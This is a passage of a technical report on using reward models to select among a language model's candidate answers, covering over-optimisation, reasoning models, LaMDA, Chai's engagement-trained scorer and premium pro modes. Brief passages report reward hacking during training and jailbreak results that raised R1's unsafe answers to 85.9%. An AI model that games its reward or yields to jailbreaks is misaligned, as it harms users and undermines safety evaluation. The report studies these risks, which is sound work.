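Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers, and C measures how rare good answers are. If the goal is to return any good answer, and a share p of the language model's answers are good, then C = 1/p. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and ε is 0.1, the worst-case loss is at least 0.1 when one answer in 16 is good and at least 0.25 when one in 100 is. A reward model is therefore least dependable when good answers are rare, which is when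 searching for them would help most.

Over-optimisation limits how much quality an operator can gain from extra samples, but it doesn't rule out using a small number of them. OpenAI's scorer still gave a strong result with 1,000 samples, so a better reward model can greatly raise the number of samples at which quality starts to fall. Researchers have also tried combining several reward models or restricting how far selection can stray from ordinary answers, with varying success according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

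### Reasoning and search with the same computation

The best test would compare a reasoning version and a reward-guided version of the same base model, using equal computation. None of the studies above does this, but several come close enough to be useful.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, on maths problems from 2024 competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o answers take about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, yet voting among them barely improved the result. DeepSeek's researchers attribute this to the answers being sampled independently, so later ones can't build on or correct earlier ones. But a vote fails whenever correct answers are in the minority, and a good reward model might have found them. R1 and GPT-4o may also differ in abilities other than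 reasoning.

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports the same pattern for other methods. Models without reasoning training still performed worse than reasoning models, even with large budgets for extra computation. However, the paper covers only methods that don't use a trained reward model.

Results from two papers allow a rough comparison with a reasoning model. Jeong and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide eight candidates from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 76.2% on MATH-500. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 83.9% with one answer.

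If a solution is L tokens long, the search generates about 8L tokens. Each takes 6 billion operations to generate and 14 billion to score, for a total of 160L billion operations. The small reasoning model needs 3 billion operations per token, so it could generate about 53L tokens with the same amount of computation. For solutions of 550 tokens, the average for an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier table, that is about 29,000 tokens. DeepSeek's researchers don't report how many tokens their small model generated, but it probably averaged fewer than this, since R1 itself needed fewer than 9,000 on harder problems.

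On this estimate, the reasoning model was more accurate, used less arithmetic, and didn't need a reward model. But it had the advantage of learning from a far larger model, and the user would probably wait longer because it generates its tokens one after another.

Reasoning helps even when the model's weights stay the same. According to *Exstill*, Qwen3-4B scored 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with thinking turned on and 41.7 with it turned off. That 14-point gain is much larger than the 1.5 points that the weighted vote added to a plain vote on GPQA.

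DeepSeek's training method suggests that training could use a better signal than a reward model provides during a live request. For maths and code, its researchers avoided learned reward models and rewarded R1 for answers that matched a known solution or programs that passed tests. These checks are harder to fool than a reward model, but for maths they need a known correct answer, which a live request usually lacks.

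### Preferences are a different case

Studies of reward guidance for alignment (making a model behave as people want) mostly measured how much guidance improved preference scores for small models with little preference training. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, FaRMA greatly improved such models, but training them on the same preferences worked about as well. Commercial models have already had preference training.

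A short derivation shows what guidance could still contribute. Preference training usually rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for straying from the original model p(y | x). If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is a model that writes each answer with a probability proportional to

p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Guidance with weight w, applied to complete answers, multiplies this by exp(w · r(x, y)). The result is proportional to

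p(y | x) · exp((1/β + w) · r(x, y))

Guiding a model with the same reward model used to train it produces the model that the developer would have got from training with a weaker penalty. The guidance therefore only strengthens a preference whose strength the developer has already chosen. It can add something new if training fell short of the ideal or if the guide uses a different reward, such as one customer's own rules.

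DeepSeek's results show how much of a reward model's benefit can come from training. In R1's last training stage, the researchers added reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its score on the AIME math exam rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The stage also included other training, so the reward models may not account for the whole gain. The researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they found that more could lead to reward hacking. Using the same reward models to guide the finished model's decoding would risk further reward hacking.

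Reasoning tokens don't replace preference training. In OpenAI's tests, human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks. A reward model for good writing would have helped more with those tasks, if OpenAI had one it trusted.

Safety is the part of alignment where reasoning tokens have helped. OpenAI taught o1-preview its safety rules and trained it to reason about them before answering, a method it later named deliberative alignment. On a difficult set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and edge cases, 93.4% of o1-preview's answers were safe, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's. o1-preview was also slightly more willing to answer harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more. Like reward guidance, deliberative alignment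 uses extra computation to steer each answer, but it only requires the serving engine to generate more tokens.

The improvement depends on the training, because a model can reason at length without considering safety. When DeepSeek's researchers added jailbreak instructions to their own safety questions, R1's share of unsafe answers rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. o1's share rose only from 9.0% to 12.1%, but o1 refused 79.8% of those requests. The researchers suspect that a separate filter caused many of the refusals. Adding DeepSeek's own filter reduced R1's unsafe share under attack to 4.3%. DeepSeek and OpenAI may therefore have relied on a second system to judge the text even with reasoning models.

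### Did training remove the demand?

For general preferences, training had clearly provided much of the benefit. The evidence is less clear for hard reasoning problems. If training had made selecting among samples unnecessary, well-trained reasoning models should gain little from extra samples. The table shows how majority voting affects AIME 2024 scores, using figures from OpenAI and *DeepSeek-R1*.

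| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's outputs | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 |

The gain from selection is small for GPT-4o, which rarely finds the right answer, largest for a model that finds it about half the time, and smaller again for better models. Reasoning training can therefore increase the gain at first and later reduce it. R1 produced at least one correct answer in 64 attempts on 90.0% of the problems, so even a perfect scorer could have beaten voting by only about three points. On GPQA, voting raised accuracy from 50.6% to 56.1% for GPT-4o, but only from 77.3% to 78.0% for o1.

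Selecting among several answers helps more on harder benchmarks. In the experiment by Tomihari and Ichikawa, selection did not improve Gemma 4 31B's score on MATH-500, which was already 98.6%, but raised its score on newer coding problems by more than four points. Customers have little reason to pay for several answers to routine questions, and more reason when the model solves their problem only some of the time.

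The guide to the V1 engine of vLLM, an open-source serving system, invites users to report anything that worked in the old engine but not in the new one. A removed feature can be restored only if demand is strong, and per-request logits processors are still on the list of removed features. This suggests that few operators needed them badly enough to ask for them back, but operators also had alternatives, such as loading a processor at startup or scoring complete answers outside the engine.

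vLLM's users are also mostly people who run open models themselves, and their requests may differ from those of commercial customers. What customers buy would be better evidence of demand, but when o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched, neither company sold the reranked answers from its benchmark results.

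## Which deployed products did score candidate answers?

Some companies used learned scorers to pick answers in their products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic used them for benchmark results. Google described selecting answers this way in its Bard and Gemini assistants. Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk with fictional characters, selected replies with a trained reward model and measured how its users responded.

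### LaMDA: one model for writing and scoring

LaMDA was a family of dialogue models from Google with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe how it chose each reply:

1. The model writes several candidate replies.
2. The same model rates each candidate for safety, and the system drops those below a threshold.
3. The system ranks the rest by a quality score and returns the top one.

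The quality score of a reply is

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

A sensible reply fits the conversation and doesn't contradict anything in it. A specific reply would not suit many other conversations, so "Me too" is not specific. Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and another has 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The second has the higher unweighted sum, but sensibleness counts three times, so the first scores 3.5 and the second 3.3, and the user receives the first.

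Google paid crowdworkers to label replies from 6,400 dialogues for quality and from 8,000 dialogues for safety. It then fine-tuned LaMDA on texts that each contained a conversation, a reply, the name of an attribute and a rating of 0 or 1. To score a new reply, the system appends the attribute's name and uses the probability the model assigns to the desired rating.

Because LaMDA scores its own replies, it has already processed the conversation and the reply, and each score needs only a few more tokens. A separate reward model of the same size would have to process both again, and its weights would take up another 274 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. LaMDA also needs no second tokenizer. However, Google had to train the scoring ability into every new version of the model.

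The fine-tuned LaMDA gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that a model without fine-tuning might have to be orders of magnitude larger to match that. Selection explains only part of this result, because Google also used the scores to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 good ones and trained LaMDA on those. The baseline, which had no fine-tuning, already chose among 16 candidates, so LaMDA's advantage did not come simply from writing more candidates. The baseline ranked them by log-likelihood and length, much like vLLM's old best_of option.

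### Chai: a reward model tested on live users

Chai's chatbot used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. It wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model built on GPT-2 picked the one to send. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained that reward model on user behaviour instead of human ratings in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. A reply counted as good if the user kept writing after it, and as bad if the user pressed the button for a new one.

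Chai then randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the reward model. It mainly measured how many messages a user sent per conversation and what share of new users were active on a given day after their first conversation (retention). One thirty-day test compared three reward models, each with a different target.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in messages per conversation | Change in retention at day 30 |
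|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first target produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 points, so the second and third targets are hard to tell apart, but both did better than the first. The choice of target mattered more than the size of the reward model. In another test, a reward model with 124 million parameters, about 2% of the chatbot's size, lengthened conversations by 28%. One six times as large lengthened them by 33%, and doubling that size brought no further gain.

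These results measure what users did, so they are better evidence of commercial value than a higher reward score. But Chai ran the tests on its own product, and the preprint still has blanks where some numbers should be. A user who keeps chatting is valuable to an entertainment app, but that doesn't mean the replies were accurate or good for the user. Thoppilan and colleagues explicitly aimed for interesting replies without trying to prolong the conversation.

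GPT-J was also a weak model by later standards, and Chai had not trained it on preferences, so it would be expected to gain a lot from selection even if training had removed the need for selection in stronger products. Irvine and colleagues also tried a better chatbot, a different fine-tuned version of GPT-J called Pygmalion. It lengthened conversations by 16% without a reward model and by 54% with one. The gain from selection was about as large as for the original chatbot, but Pygmalion was still a 6-billion-parameter model, much less capable than a modern assistant.

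Irvine and colleagues saw selection as a first step towards PPO, which would train the chatbot itself on the same reward. They started with selection, which did not change the chatbot's weights, because it was quick and convenient.

### Why short replies helped

Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight lengthened Chai's conversations by a further 6.9%, and increasing it from four to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. Irvine and colleagues kept four as a compromise between quality, delay and cost.

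They also measured the effect of delay by deliberately adding waiting time. One extra second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. By these figures, users would have benefited from eight candidates instead of four if the change added no more than about two seconds. A system with enough hardware could probably have met that limit, since an engine can generate eight replies in parallel. The cost of computation was therefore probably the stronger reason to stop at four.

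Short replies keep delay and cost low. Irvine and colleagues do not base their argument on a particular reply length, so suppose a chat reply has 50 tokens. The 20-millisecond decode step and 500-token prompt are the same as in the earlier worked example. Four replies would be ready after one second, whereas four 500-token answers from an ordinary assistant would take ten seconds.

The four short replies come to 200 decoded tokens, fewer than half as many as one 500-token answer. If they share the prompt's cache, they occupy

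500 · 50 + 4 · 50² / 2 = 30,000 token-steps

of memory, compared with 375,000 for the single long answer. Scoring is cheap as well. Chai's reward model read up to 256 tokens of conversation for each candidate, or about 1,000 tokens in all. With 124 million parameters, that takes about 0.25 trillion operations, roughly a tenth of the 2.4 trillion that GPT-J needs to write the four replies. The reward model's weights take up only 0.25 GB.

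An assistant that writes reports or code lacks most of these advantages. Its answers take longer to finish, each discarded candidate wastes more text, and a 124-million-parameter model probably couldn't determine whether the code works.

### Drafts in Bard and Gemini

Google's general assistants are the most important exception, because they wrote long answers and had non-paying users. Google announced Bard in 2023 as a service that ran on LaMDA (*An important next step on our AI journey*). *An overview of Bard* describes a procedure with the same outline as LaMDA's, in which Bard drafted several versions of a response, checked them against safety rules, ranked the remaining ones by quality, and returned one or more of the best.

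Google kept this description when it renamed Bard as Gemini. According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, the app drafts several versions of a response, checks each for safety, ranks the rest by quality and presents the highest-scoring version or versions. A Google help page explains how users could open unselected drafts of the latest response, unless that response used an extension.

The overview does not name the ranking method. It describes a reward model only as part of training. That model could also have ranked the drafts, but so could a scorer inside the language model, as in LaMDA, or a simpler rule. Google last updated the overview in July 2024, before it released its reasoning models, so the procedure may not apply to the app's current models.

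Even with these gaps, the Gemini app weakens the claim that selecting among full answers is too expensive for a mass-market product. Generating two drafts doubles the number of tokens the model decodes, and Google was apparently willing to pay for that on at least some prompts. But Google controlled the number of drafts and did not charge by the token, so it could spend more or less on a prompt without changing anyone's bill.

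### Premium modes that explore in parallel

Google and OpenAI also sell modes that use far more computation on hard problems. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 to subscribers of its Ultra plan, then $250 a month. According to Google, as quoted in Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and may revise or combine them over time.

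Revising and combining are different from best-of-N, which returns one candidate unchanged. The language model could combine the candidates itself, without a trained reward model, as in Tomihari and Ichikawa's method. A system with parallel chains of thought could also take a majority vote. According to InfoQ (2025), Google used new reinforcement learning techniques to teach the model to use longer reasoning paths. That training would fit a model that merges its own ideas, but it doesn't rule out a separate scorer.

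InfoQ reports that Deep Think's extra reasoning time makes it unsuitable for interactive chat, and that it sometimes times out. Google also limited Ultra subscribers to 10 Deep Think prompts a day, compared with 500 for the ordinary Pro model, under terms it still displayed in May 2026.

Google has since replaced daily counts with limits based on computation. A subscriber's allowance now refreshes every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit, and Google warns that Deep Think can use it up faster. 9to5Google (2026) reports that Ultra now costs $100 a month for 5 times the allowance of the cheaper Pro plan, or $200 for 20 times. Google includes Deep Think only in "eligible" Ultra plans. It offers API access only to selected researchers, engineers and companies, according to its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The announcement reports benchmark results and early uses but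 does not explain how the mode arrives at a single answer.

OpenAI's pro models have clearer prices. The table shows standard rates per million tokens. GPT-6 Astra has no separate pro model, so its row gives its ordinary rate, which also applies in pro mode.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | $150 | $600 |
| o3-pro | $20 | $80 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $30 | $180 |
| GPT-6 Astra in pro mode | $10 | $50 |

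The first two rows come from OpenAI's *o1-pro* and *o3-pro*, and the Astra rate comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The fall in price per token overstates how much cheaper a request has become. According to *GPT-6 Astra Pro*, a page from the model reseller OpenRouter, pro mode uses far more reasoning tokens, so a typical request costs several times as much as an ordinary one and takes much longer. In effect, OpenAI now charges for more tokens instead of charging more per token. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a later price list, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, and again has no separate pro model.

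OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* describes the last of the three separate models in the table. Some requests take several minutes. To avoid timeouts, OpenAI recommends background mode, in which the developer's program submits a request and collects the result later. OpenAI lists structured output and function calling as supported features, but not streaming.

GPT-5.5 Pro also has no discount for cached input, which matters when a developer sends the same long document repeatedly. Suppose a request has 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, including reasoning. With GPT-5.5 Pro, the input costs $3.00 and the output $3.60. With GPT-5.5, if the whole prompt is already in the cache, the input costs 5 cents and the output 60 cents. The Pro request costs about ten times as much, although its output rate is only six times as high.

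The sixfold output rate could pay for six parallel chains of thought with only one billed, a more expensive way of running a single chain, or a higher profit margin. OpenAI says only that GPT-5.5 Pro "uses more compute to think harder". When the first pro mode appeared in 2024, the DeepLearning.AI article *Higher Reasoning* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the algorithm behind it.

Neither Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* names a learned scorer. Chai's paper and the LaMDA paper each name one and describe how the company trained it. The premium modes are evidence that some customers will pay high prices and wait minutes for an answer. That willingness would also make best-of-N practical, but it isn't evidence that a reward model already selects the answers they buy.

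### One score for a finished task

LaMDA, Chai's chatbot and the Gemini app all scored complete replies, so they never had to interrupt the decode loop to compute a reward. In each case, the company also chose what to reward. Chai could switch its target from longer conversations to fewer rejected replies for all its users at once, but a user who preferred short, factual replies could not supply a different reward model.

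Scoring completed work takes a smaller share of the total time as the task gets longer. For example, a coding agent might write 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands and end with a 2,000-token change to some software. At 20 milliseconds per token, the writing takes about 17 minutes. An 8-billion-parameter reward model then reads the finished change and a 500-token description of the task. By the earlier estimate for an H100, processing those 2,500 tokens takes less than a tenth of a second.

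If the same reward model ran at every token and each pass took as long as a decode step, it would add another 17 minutes. If it scored the output every 200 tokens, the agent would have to stop 250 times. A generative grader that wrote a 1,000-token critique of the finished change would add only 20 seconds, or 2%. The user loses little by waiting for that check, because an unfinished change is usually useless. The grader can also run tests on the finished software, which it couldn't do on half a line of code.

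Choosing among several runs is a different matter, since the operator has to pay for every run. Four parallel runs decode 200,000 tokens, however cheap the grader is. A less expensive procedure is to grade one run and start another only if it fails. Suppose each run has an independent 70% chance of success and the grader never makes a mistake. With a limit of four runs, the average number needed is

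1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ ≈ 1.4

Both procedures succeed 99.2% of the time, but retrying uses about a third of the computation. In the worst case, retrying makes the user wait over an hour instead of 17 minutes. Real runs would succeed less often, because an agent that misunderstands a task once is likely to misunderstand it again. Retrying also depends more on an accurate pass mark, because the grader must recognise a bad run without others to compare it with, instead of only having to rank a good run first among four.
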